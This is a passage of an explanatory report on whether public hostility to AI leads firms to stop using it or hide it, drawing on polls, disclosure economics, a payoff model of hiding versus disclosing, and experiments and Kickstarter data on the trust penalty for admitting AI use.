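# Does public backlash against AI use make firms hide it or use it less?

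## What counts as backlash, restraint and concealment

Firms use artificial intelligence to write copy, make images, answer customers and do much of their office work, and a large part of the public dislikes it. Backlash is public hostility to AI use that harms a firm, such as by reducing its sales, staff, reputation or political support. Many critics hope this harm will lead firms to use less AI, but a firm can also keep using AI and let fewer people know about it. It is hard to tell which happens more, and when, because a firm that hides its AI use looks much like one that has reduced it from the outside.

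Advertising shows why it is hard to tell restraint from concealment. Early in 2026 the trade magazine Digiday reported that brands were pulling back on AI messaging as public distrust grew. In the same article, Justin Booth-Clibborn of the production company Passion warned brands against posing as anti-AI, because "if you scratch below the surface, AI is being used everywhere". Passion uses generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) in its work for clients. Viewers of that year's campaigns might well have noticed less talk of AI than before, but they could not have inferred from this that agencies were using it less.

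### How many people dislike AI

Poll results on AI depend on how the question is worded, so comparing results across pollsters is a better guide than any single number. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five American surveys with random samples and left out opt-in online polls, which anyone can join. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, and only 9% chose the positive one. Without an easy middle answer, the two sides were closer. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected more harm than good from AI, while 34% expected more good.

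The longest of these series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The figure in 2021 was 37%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the figure rose from 38% to 52%, and that the total has barely changed since. Over the period since 2023, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

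Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern. The share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40%. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Firms that sell to young people therefore face a more hostile public than they did two years ago, though this may not be true of firms that sell to the middle-aged.

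This does not hold worldwide. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup report, found that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in Western countries.

### Dislike of AI and punishment of a firm

A person can dislike AI without harming any firm. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to help. In an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally. Researchers at King's College London likewise found that many people hold favourable and unfavourable views at once.

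Questions about how firms use AI are more relevant, and the answers vary widely by task. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% took a negative view of firms making advertisements with AI and 19% a positive one. Yet 75% found it acceptable for staff to brainstorm or draft advertisements with AI, provided the firm clearly disclosed it, and 53% accepted AI for the final text, images or videos. But 62% called synthetic people and voices unacceptable even with clear disclosure. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) also found differences by task, with the most acceptance for AI that translates for patients and the least for AI that decides insurance claims.

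Questions about how people would treat a particular brand come closer still to measuring backlash. In *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026), a survey of 1,539 American consumers by the consultancy Gartner, half said they would prefer to do business with brands that don't use generative AI in their messages, advertising and content. The trade newsletter Marketing Brew reported a Harris Poll survey in which 63% of consumers worldwide said they would be less likely to buy from a brand with AI-generated advertisements. But Digiday cited research by the agency VML in which only 21% said they would like a campaign less if they learned that AI had made it. The samples differ, and liking a campaign is not the same as buying from a brand, but the threefold gap is still a reason not to treat either figure as a forecast of lost sales.

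Newsweek's *Why more Americans are taking politics to the checkout* (2026), which covers political boycotts of every kind, reports that 51% of shoppers said they had stopped buying from a company over its politics in the past year. Experts on consumer behaviour warned in the article that what people tell pollsters they will do often differs from what they buy. Stating a preference for AI-free brands takes no effort, so it counts as backlash only when customers pay more or travel further to act on it.

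Political consequences are easier to see. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites CNBC's count of 48 data-center projects, worth over $150 billion, that were blocked or delayed in 2025. In Missouri, voters removed half a city council over one such project. This is certainly backlash, but it falls on the builders of AI infrastructure, and a data center is much harder to hide from its neighbours than the use of a chatbot to help write a press release.

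### What a firm can do about it

Take an invented publisher of greeting cards that makes its pictures with an image generator, and whose customers have begun to complain.

Restraint means that a firm stops using AI for a task, uses it less or does not start. For example, a publisher might stop using an image generator and hire illustrators again.

Concealment means that a firm keeps an AI use and keeps its audience from knowing. It takes four forms:

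- Silence: the publisher deletes the sentence about AI from its website.
- Renaming: it now calls the generator its "digital studio".
- Denial: it tells a journalist that human artists draw every card.
- Relocation: it buys its pictures from an outside studio that runs the same generator.

Open persistence means a firm keeps using AI, says so and bears the criticism. The publisher prints "made with AI" on the back of each card and answers the angry letters.

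AI washing means overstating AI use. In this case, the publisher employs only human illustrators but tells investors that an AI platform designs its cards. Firms usually do this to appeal to an audience that likes AI, so it is hardly a response to backlash, but it distorts the same public record. A firm may even boast to investors about a system it hides from customers.

This report classifies each use of AI separately, because a firm can respond differently for different uses. The publisher might drop AI pictures, which customers see, and quietly keep AI-written product descriptions, which they do not notice. Individuals do the same. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* describes how viewers of a July video by the YouTuber Hank Green accused him of writing the script with ChatGPT. Green denied it, admitted that he had come to rely too much on AI for research, and later published a policy restricting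 his own use. If the denial was true, it concealed nothing, and the policy counts as restraint only if he follows it. Silence is also ambiguous, because some firms say nothing about AI for fear of their customers, and others because it has never occurred to them that anybody would ask.

### The argument for concealment

The case for expecting concealment runs as follows.

1. Audiences punish AI use that they know about.
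2. Hiding an AI use avoids enough of that punishment to be worth the trouble.
3. The AI remains worth using, even after the cost and risk of hiding it.
4. So firms hide their AI use and do not stop.

A firm can gain by hiding its use of AI when people object to the AI itself and would have been content with the same product had they not known. If customers leave because a support chatbot gives wrong answers, hiding that it is a chatbot gains the firm nothing, since they would leave either way. The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, sales or funding when a firm or person admits to using AI. Experiments find such a penalty, though its size varies a good deal with the setting.

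Whether hiding AI use works depends on the detection probability, the chance that somebody discovers it. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults, 25% thought they could always or usually tell AI text from human text, 22% thought so for music and 35% for video. The survey did not test whether they could. The publisher's own illustrators might also find out, because they know what has happened to their commissions, and a journalist can run the cards through detection software.

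The premise that AI remains worth using is the best supported of the three, at least for office work. In February 2026, 38% of employed Americans told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for tasks at work, and Axios cites a finding by the software company Muck Rack that 80% of public relations professionals use generative AI. Although a figure like that shows AI's value to a trade as a whole, it does not show that every use remains worthwhile when customers object. A firm may lose little by giving up one unpopular use and keeping the rest.

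### The argument for restraint

The rival argument starts from the same hostility and ends with firms using less.

1. A hidden AI use is likely to come to light.
2. When it does, the firm loses more than it would have lost by admitting the use.
3. That risk outweighs what the AI is worth to the firm.
4. Admitting the use from the start would also cost more than the AI is worth.
5. So firms stop.

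The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which is easy to leave out. If exposure is likely and damaging, hiding AI use is a bad idea, but a firm could still disclose it and put up with the complaints. Backlash produces restraint only when using AI openly would also do the firm more harm than good.

The exposure penalty is the loss a firm suffers when someone else reveals its hidden AI use. Some experimental evidence suggests that it is larger than the disclosure penalty. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the researcher Oliver Schilke calls exposure by a third party the worst possible outcome for trust. It is much less clear how often third parties expose hidden AI use.

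Both arguments can hold at once, for different uses of AI. Many people hear a cloned voice in a television advertisement, and any of them may notice something odd. Most Americans object to such a voice even when the firm discloses it, so one would expect restraint. Only a few colleagues see an AI draft of a press release before a person rewrites it. Hardly anyone outside the firm could detect the AI use, and it saves time. If backlash leads firms to conceal AI use anywhere, it should be in work like this.

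Managers also have to know how their audience feels about AI, and many seem not to. Digiday reports research by the advertising trade body IAB and Sonata Insights in which 82% of advertising executives believed that Gen Z and millennial consumers felt positively about AI-generated advertisements, while only 45% of those consumers did. An executive who wrongly believes that consumers approve has no reason to hide AI use or stop it, and will continue openly until they complain.

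### Why disclosures cannot settle the question

Suppose that 50 of 100 firms use AI and 40 of those 50 say so. A year after a backlash, only 15 firms say they use it. The others could have stopped using AI, kept using it without saying so, or done some of both.

| | Before | After, if firms stopped | After, if firms hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Firms that say so | 40 | 15 | 15 |
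| Disclosure gap | 10 | 5 | 35 |

The disclosure gap is the difference between how much AI firms use and how much of that use they disclose. If 50 firms use AI and 40 say so publicly, the gap is 10 firms. If only 15 say so after a backlash, the gap could have shrunk to 5 because 30 firms stopped using AI, or grown to 35 because none stopped and more hid it. Public statements would fall from 40 to 15 in both cases, and the same fall would fit any number of remaining users between 20 and 50.

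The 15 statements show only that at least 15 firms use AI, and AI washing, in which firms claim AI they do not have, makes even that uncertain. If ten of the original 40 firms had made such false claims, part of the drop is due to firms no longer making them. Loose vocabulary also makes such counts less reliable, because a firm can drop out by changing a word. JUST Capital, an organisation that ranks companies on responsible business practice, reviewed AI disclosures at 110 companies, most of them with strong records of reporting on other subjects, and found the reporting inconsistent and without common definitions.

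Distinguishing concealment from restraint requires a second measure of AI use that doesn't depend on what firms say in public. This could come from confidential government surveys or from software that looks for traces of AI in published work. Surveys may still miss hidden use, because a manager who hides AI from customers may also hide it from a statistician if he doubts that his answer will stay private.

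Because AI use has been growing, even a perfect count of users has to be compared with the count in a similar industry that had no backlash. Suppose the second measure shows 50 users both before and after the backlash, while the number in the comparison industry rises from 50 to 70. Hostility has then kept about 20 firms from starting to use AI, which also counts as restraint, even though no firm cut back.

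## A model of the choice between stopping, hiding and disclosing

A firm that hides its AI use relies on its audience to infer nothing from its silence. Economists have studied this kind of strategy since the early 1980s, and they first concluded that it should always fail.

### Why silence should give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the reasoning with boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. He can say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to what he said. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is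 empty. If buyers reason this way, the seller gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the strongest temptation to mislead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by behaving differently, the buyer treats any missing data with "extreme skepticism" and the salesman reveals everything that matters.

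Economists call this process unravelling, because one group after another starts to disclose. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, observers will assume that the rest have their group's average, 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades too. Once they do, the average of the remaining students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 also show their grades, and so on down to the lowest grades.

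If customers dislike AI, the firms that use none have the most to gain from saying so, and they would announce it. Customers would then think worse of the firms that said nothing. A firm that used AI for a tenth of its work would disclose this so that customers didn't assume it used AI for everything. Eventually only the heaviest users would stay silent, and customers would infer from their silence that they were heavy users. Firms could therefore not hide their AI use, and a backlash would lead them either to use less AI or to keep using it openly.

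### Why the audience often cannot tell

Unravelling occurs only if the audience can check the firm's claims and knows that the firm has something to report. Milgrom acknowledged that this is a strong assumption, because his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One reason is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information to release. Suppose that one in four of Smith's students has no grades yet and cannot prove it. Students with averages below about 2.67 then keep quiet. Half of the silent students have no grades, and their expected average is 3.0. The other half have poor grades, averaging 2.33. Observers therefore value a silent student at about 2.67, so silence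 helps a student with 2.4 but would hurt one with 2.8. If a larger share of students had no grades, more of the rest would keep quiet.

A firm that hides in this way can still reveal later that it was withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. If the managers then produce evidence that things are not as bad as feared, they must have had it all along. For example, if a newspaper exposes a greeting-card publisher's use of AI and the publisher responds with records showing that AI drew only a third of its cards, it also shows that it already knew about the AI use.

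AI use fits Dye's explanation well, since some silent firms use no AI and others have suppliers that use it without telling them. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance workers, found that the most common practice was to reveal AI use only when a client asked. Only three workers (7%) said they would not disclose it at all. AI was so widespread in their work that mentioning it unprompted often felt unnecessary or awkward. A client who correctly guessed from their silence that they used AI would often have been wrong to think they kept quiet out of guilt.

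Firms that use no AI can't prove it as easily as a seller can open a box of apples. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) points out that observers who think AI use is common and advantageous may doubt anybody who claims not to use it, and suspect them of hiding their use to avoid the stigma. Unravelling starts with the firms that have the best news, so it may never start if nobody believes them.

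Even where proof is easy, often only some firms disclose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) gives the example of nutrition labels, which makers of healthier foods tend to provide voluntarily and makers of less healthy foods often omit.

### Harsher punishment and harder hiding

If audiences cannot tell whether a silent firm uses AI, they could try punishing hidden use more severely when they find it. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about crime in 1968. As *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* explains it, detection costs money and a regulator can save by inspecting less and raising the fine, so it should set the fine as high as possible. The argument assumes that offenders do nothing to avoid detection. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) let offenders pay to make detection less likely and found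 that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one.

In *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, Friehe and Miceli (2016) model an offender who minimises the sum of his expected punishment (the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction) and his spending on avoidance. He keeps spending until one more dollar would reduce his expected punishment by only a dollar. A larger sanction makes every reduction in the probability of detection worth more to him, so he spends more on hiding.

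For example, suppose the probability of detection is 1/(1 + x), where x is the amount spent on hiding. If the sanction is 4, an offender minimizes his expected cost by spending 1 on hiding. The authorities then detect him half the time, so his expected punishment is 2 and his total expected cost is 3. If the sanction rises to 16, he spends 3 and the authorities detect him only a quarter of the time. His expected punishment doubles to 4, although the sanction has quadrupled.

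However, his total cost has risen from 3 to 7, so anyone who would gain 5 from the offence will now give it up. Harsher punishment therefore leaves fewer offenders, but those who remain are harder to find. Friehe and Miceli show that the number of offences can rise instead, but only if the authorities respond to the harsher punishment by putting less effort into detection.

A boycott is also a sanction, and the more customers a firm expects to lose, the more effort it has reason to put into hiding its AI use. A publisher that expects to lose a few customers might delete the sentence about AI from its website. One that expects to lose half of them has reason to buy its pictures through an outside studio, make its staff sign confidentiality agreements and pay someone to redraw the misshapen hands that can give away AI images.

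Adding a penalty for the hiding itself also has limits. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that it discourages offenders from hiding but gives those who still hide a reason to work harder at concealing that they did. He would rather change how investigators gather evidence, for instance by exploiting the difficulty of keeping a secret among several people. That would suit AI use in firms, where staff usually have to cooperate to conceal it.

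Researchers draw different policy conclusions from avoidance. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled price-fixing cartels and found that higher fines could lead to higher overcharges, but only when a leniency programme, which rewards members who confess, was in force. Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, points out that avoidance burdens the offender and can therefore replace part of the punishment. By the same reasoning, a publisher that spends heavily on hiding its image generator loses part of the saving from using it, and if hiding it becomes expensive enough, the publisher will do better to hire an illustrator.

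### The three payoffs

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the choice between stopping, hiding and disclosing for creators on a platform such as YouTube. The platform requires them to label work made with AI, runs software that looks for unlabelled AI work, and can penalise creators whom the software exposes. Each creator publishes one work and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

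| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Quality of AI work, where human work has quality 1 | 1 |
| f | Audience acceptance: the fraction of its value that a work keeps when the audience knows AI made it | Varies from 0 to 1 |
| β | Detection accuracy: the chance that the software recognises hidden AI work | 0.6 |
| k | Trust loss: the fraction of the remaining value that survives exposure | 0.8 |
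| p | Penalty that the platform imposes on an exposed creator | 0 |
| r | Commission: the platform's share of revenue | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of producing human work | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost factor: the cost of AI work as a fraction of c | 0.4 |

A low f means a hostile audience, and a low k means a large loss of trust. The values of β, k, r and c are those Wu and colleagues use in their figures. Setting v at 1 makes AI work as good as human work, and setting δ at 0.4 makes it cost 0.2 to produce, compared with 0.5 for human work. Setting p at 0 means that only the audience punishes the firm, as when a firm breaks no rule by keeping quiet.

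The payoffs are:

- No AI: (1 − r) − c
- Hide: (1 − r) × [β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc
- Disclose: (1 − r)fv − δc

A creator who uses no AI keeps 70% of the revenue from a work of quality 1 and pays 0.5 to make it, which leaves a profit of 0.2. A creator who uses AI and discloses it pays only 0.2, but the audience discounts the work to a fraction f of its value, so the profit is 0.7f − 0.2.

If the creator hides the AI use, the software exposes them with probability β. The audience then discounts the work twice, once because AI made it and again because the creator hid this. With probability 1 − β, nobody notices and the audience values the work at its full quality. With the numbers above, the expected payoff from hiding is 0.336f + 0.08.

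The model thus includes a penalty for disclosure and one for exposure. When f is 0.6, a creator loses 40% of the work's value by admitting to using AI, and 52% if the software exposes the AI use.

### One creator and three audiences

Hiding AI use yields more than using no AI when 0.336f + 0.08 is greater than 0.2, which means when acceptance, f, is above about 0.36. Creators below that level therefore use no AI. Those between it and about 0.77 hide their use, and those above 0.77 disclose it because disclosing then yields more than hiding.

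Consider a creator of short animated films whose audience gradually turns against AI.

| Audience acceptance (f) | No AI | Hide | Disclose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 | Disclose |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | Hide |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.01 | No AI |

When acceptance is 0.8, the audience hardly minds AI and the creator labels the films, though hiding would pay almost as well. When acceptance falls to 0.6, the creator removes the label but keeps using AI. Labelled AI films would still earn slightly more than hand-made ones, so a creator who could not hide the AI would keep using it openly. At 0.3, exposure would be so costly that the creator goes back to drawing by hand, despite a 40% chance of escaping notice.

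The films and the software stay the same, and only the audience's hostility to AI changes. A small rise in hostility makes this creator hide AI use instead of disclosing it, and a larger rise makes the creator stop using AI.

Some audiences can accept AI use far more than others at the same time. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no disclosure penalty among software code reviewers in a setting where AI use is normal, which would put their f close to 1.

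### Changing one thing at a time

Each row of the next table changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Creators who use no AI | Creators who hide | Creators who disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f below 0.36 | f from 0.36 to 0.77 | f above 0.77 |
| Penalty p = 0.2 | f below 0.57 | Nobody | f above 0.57 |
| Detection accuracy β = 0.9 | f below 0.57 | Nobody | f above 0.57 |
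| AI quality v = 1.5 | Nobody | f below 0.77 | f above 0.77 |

A penalty of 0.2 reduces the expected payoff from hiding by 0.084, enough that every creator does better by either disclosing AI use or not using AI. The smallest penalty that has this effect is about 0.17. Among the creators who used to hide their AI use, those with acceptance below 0.57 stop using AI, and those above it start to disclose. Wu and colleagues assume that acceptance is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the cutoffs are also shares of all creators. AI use falls from 64% of creators to 43%, while disclosed use rises from 23% to 43%. About half of the creators who hid their AI use therefore stop using AI, and the rest disclose it.

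Better detection also eliminates hiding once accuracy exceeds about 79%, even with no penalty from the platform. Wu and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which leading detectors were often less than 80% accurate. Those results are weak evidence about today's detectors and generators, but they suggest that realistic accuracy can fall on either side of that threshold.

When AI quality rises to 1.5, hiding AI use earns at least 0.22, even for a creator whose audience would see no value in AI work, so no creator has a reason to abstain. The boundary between hiding and disclosing stays at 0.77 because, with no penalty, better AI raises the revenue from both in the same proportion. All the creators who start using AI because it has improved therefore hide it.

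The trust loss matters just as much. If k were 1, exposure would reduce the work's value no more than disclosure does, and hiding would beat disclosing for every creator whose audience discounted AI work at all. If k is 0.5, exposure halves the value left after the audience's discount, and no creator hides. The model includes no preference for honesty, so creators disclose only because the penalty for exposure is larger than the penalty for disclosure and detection is likely enough for that difference to affect their choice.

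Moderate hostility, weak detection and good AI are therefore the conditions that favour hiding. Hostility alone can push a creator either way.

### A backlash across a whole platform

A real backlash changes many audiences at once. Suppose acceptance falls by the same proportion for every creator, AI quality stays at 1, and the platform imposes no penalty.

| Fall in acceptance | Use no AI | Hide | Disclose |
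|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 41% | 23% |
| By a quarter | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| By half | 71% | 29% | 0% |

When acceptance falls by a quarter, disclosed use falls from 23% to zero, but total use falls only from 64% to 52%. Some creators stop using AI, but more start hiding it, so hidden use rises from 41% to 52%. When acceptance falls by half, total use drops to 29%, all of it hidden.

With the same creators and technology, the model thus supports the argument for concealment when the backlash is mild and the argument for restraint when it is severe. Even the mild backlash produces some restraint, because it pushes the most hostile audiences below the cutoff at which hiding AI use is worthwhile.

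In the full model, the platform sets the penalty for hiding rather than leaving punishment to the audience, and it chooses the penalty that brings in the most commission. With AI quality at 1, it would choose about 0.17, just enough to end hiding. With AI quality at 1.5, it would choose about 0.37, and creators with acceptance between 0.27 and 0.48 would go on hiding. If the penalty were severe enough to stop them, the platform would also lose valuable AI work. At this quality, the platform would earn more if it had no labelling rule and relied on its software alone. Above a quality of about 1.76, it would impose no penalty. Wu and colleagues describe this as a progression from strict deterrence to eventual deregulation as AI improves.

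### What the model leaves out

The audience in this model is much more trusting than Grossman's, because it values every unlabelled work at full quality unless the software flags it. Yet in the original example, with no penalty and AI quality at 1, AI made about 32% of the unlabelled works that the software did not flag.

Suppose instead that the audience of a creator with acceptance of 0.6 assumed that all unlabelled work came from AI. Hiding would then yield 0.17 and disclosing 0.22, so the creator would disclose, consistent with the unravelling argument. But a creator who drew everything by hand would lose 0.08 on each work, because the audience would discount that unlabelled work too. This suspicion discourages hiding, but it also makes avoiding AI less rewarding unless human creators can prove they did the work themselves.

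*AI and the research assistant* (2026), which examines disclosure in economics working papers, does allow readers to draw such inferences. An author's loss of reputation depends on how likely readers think it is that he personally used AI. An author who withholds the truth also suffers personally, for example from a bad conscience. If all authors have the same preferences, the model predicts that papers with disclosures will have more authors on average than silent papers, because a statement that "we" used AI does not reveal who did. The data contradicted this, as single authors disclosed more than the model could explain. People evidently differ in how much they mind staying silent, a difference that Wu and colleagues leave out.

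The model also holds detection accuracy fixed, so creators cannot respond to a penalty by making their AI use harder to detect, as Malik's offenders would. In the example, with a penalty of 0.2, hiding becomes worthwhile again for some creators if accuracy falls from 0.60 to below 0.58. A creator could probably cause that drop by rewording a script or redrawing a few frames, and the penalty gives him a reason to try. The model also protects human creators from false accusations by letting them clear themselves through a free appeal.

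Wu and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that acceptance values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is convenient for the mathematics. If most real audiences had values near 0.6, hiding would be far more common than in the tables above, and if most had values near 0.2, it would be rare.

A firm outside a platform also faces rivals, which the model omits by making each creator's payoff depend only on his own choice. Hiding is riskier if a competitor that sells hand-made cards might permanently win over an exposed publisher's customers. But if a competitor secretly uses AI and cuts its prices, hand-made cards become harder to sell and hiding becomes more tempting.

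The model also has no employees. In it, only software can expose a creator, and the software is equally accurate for everyone. In a company with 200 staff, the probability of detection may depend much more on how many people know about the AI use and whether a dismissed illustrator talks to a journalist.

The model also covers only one work, while a firm that hides its AI use has to avoid exposure on every work it releases. If each work has an independent 60% chance of exposure, a creator who hides AI use in five works has about a 1% chance of never being exposed. At a 5% chance per work, the probability of getting through 20 works is about 36%. One exposure may also make the audience doubt everything the creator has published before and everything that follows. The model leaves out this wider loss because k applies to only one work.

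## How much audiences punish AI use they know about

Researchers usually separate the disclosure penalty from any effect of poor quality by showing people the same work and varying only the description of how it was made.

### Trust in people and firms that admit it

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which participants consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who said nothing. The tasks ranged from writing messages and analysing data to making art. Those disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts, and some experiments involved organisations, such as investment funds. According to the University of Arizona's release on the research, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell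 by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed it fell by 20%.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that somebody is doing a job in the accepted way. Three of the experiments supported this explanation. Algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement, did not fully explain the penalty. Their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the doubts to norms that people take for granted, such as the expectation that a human did the work. If this is right, better AI will not end the penalty unless people also come to see its use as normal. That would fit the absence of a penalty among software code reviewers who work where AI is routine.

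Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments and found that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Their University of Arizona article for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), leaves open whether the penalty will fade as AI spreads.

Trust also fell with every gentler wording tested, including statements that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed what the AI produced. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

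### Money lost on Kickstarter

In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) analysed 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024 on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for creative projects in advance, usually in return for the finished product. These backers were spending their own money, whereas participants in an experiment lose nothing by giving a low trust rating. On 29 August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to say whether and how they had used AI, and it displays their answers on the project's page.

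Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose that after the rule, funding fell by 10% for projects without AI and by 46% for projects with AI. If the AI projects had followed the others, they would have kept 90% of their funding. They kept 54%, which is 40% less, and that shortfall would be the estimated effect of the rule. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, and the gap between them did stay roughly constant in the year before it.

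Using this method, Wang and Liang estimate that the rule reduced funding for AI-related projects by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. They work with logarithms, so these figures describe the proportional change for a typical project, not the fall in total dollars. Kickstarter pays out only if a project reaches its funding goal, and the share of AI-related projects that did so fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to other projects.

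Before the rule, AI-related projects raised about 25% more from backers than otherwise similar projects, and afterwards they raised about 25% less. Many creators had probably mentioned AI because it was a selling point, for instance in a gadget that recognises speech. The rule made them say what AI had contributed to their own work, which is a weaker selling point.

### Whether the keywords distort the estimate

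Wang and Liang could not observe who used AI before the rule, so they counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 132 terms, such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". Of the 1,220 projects that later disclosed AI use, 1,185 contained at least one of the terms, but so did many projects that disclosed nothing. About 15% of all projects contained one. If that share did not change after the rule, only about four in ten of the AI-related projects that ended after it carried a disclosure. The 39.8% fall is an average over projects with and without a disclosure, so the penalty for disclosure itself could well be larger.

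In a second analysis, they matched each project that disclosed AI use with a similar project from before the rule, and did the same for a group of projects that disclosed nothing. In this sample of 4,880 projects, disclosure again reduced support, lowering the funds raised by about 63% and the number of backers by about 47%.

Other errors could exaggerate the penalty. Creators who used an image generator in 2022 without saying so were counted as using no AI, but a year later they had to disclose it and would probably have been counted in the AI group. If their projects were weaker from the start, including them would lower the group's average even if no backer minded the AI. Image generators also improved quickly in this period and may have attracted hasty creators, whose poor results would be mistaken for an effect of the disclosure rule. Matching projects on their recorded characteristics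 reduces these errors only as far as those characteristics reflect quality.

Some creators presumably ignored the rule too. Wang and Liang argue that this makes their estimate conservative, but that depends on which creators hid their AI use. If skilled users conceal it and clumsy ones disclose it, the comparison will make disclosure look more harmful than it is. The evidence for a substantial loss is strong, but its exact size is much less certain.

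### Wording that helps and wording that hurts

Some creators who disclosed AI use lost far more backers than others. Wang and Liang used a language model to classify how specific each disclosure was, how personal it was, and how much of the work AI had done. They used separate software to score its emotional tone. For each feature, the table compares projects whose disclosures had it with projects whose disclosures lacked it, holding the other three features constant.

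| Feature of the disclosure | Difference in number of backers |
|---|---|
| Specific about what AI did | 50% more |
| Personal and candid | 59% more |
| Very positive in tone | 27% fewer |
| AI produced most of the work | 35% fewer |

Creators who write clearly about AI may also run better projects, so Wang and Liang tested the same features in four experiments. They took real disclosures, had ChatGPT rewrite them to reverse one feature, and asked 266 people to rate how willing they would be to pledge money on a seven-point scale. Specific statements scored 4.8 and vague ones 3.2, while restrained statements scored 4.6 and gushing ones 3.2. Readers of the vague or gushing versions were more likely to suspect AI washing and thought the creator less competent. The amount of AI made the largest difference, with willingness to pledge at 4.6 when AI had played a small part and 1.9 when it had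 done most of the work.

Everyone in these experiments read some kind of disclosure, so the results cannot show whether the best wording does as well as not disclosing at all. They are compatible with Schilke and Reimann's finding that no wording removed the penalty, since wording can reduce the penalty without removing it.

Detail does not always help, though. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small study of 40 news readers, found that trust and subscriptions fell when an article carried a detailed account of how AI had contributed, but not when it carried a one-line notice. About two-thirds of the readers still said they preferred the detailed version. Kickstarter backers may take a precise description as a sign of the creator's competence, while newspaper readers might learn from it that AI did more than they had assumed.

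The reason a firm gives for using AI can also matter. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026), an experiment with 1,171 participants, found that AI-generated news images reduced trust in news organisations compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure said. However, people reacted better when the newsroom said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money. A firm that uses AI only to cut costs could not honestly give a reason like privacy.

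### A smaller penalty for stories and poems

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, listed in Lewis's *Selling Advice*, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. In a typical experiment, everyone read text written by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some that a person had written it. The average penalty for the AI label was 6.2%, according to a release from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross (*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*).

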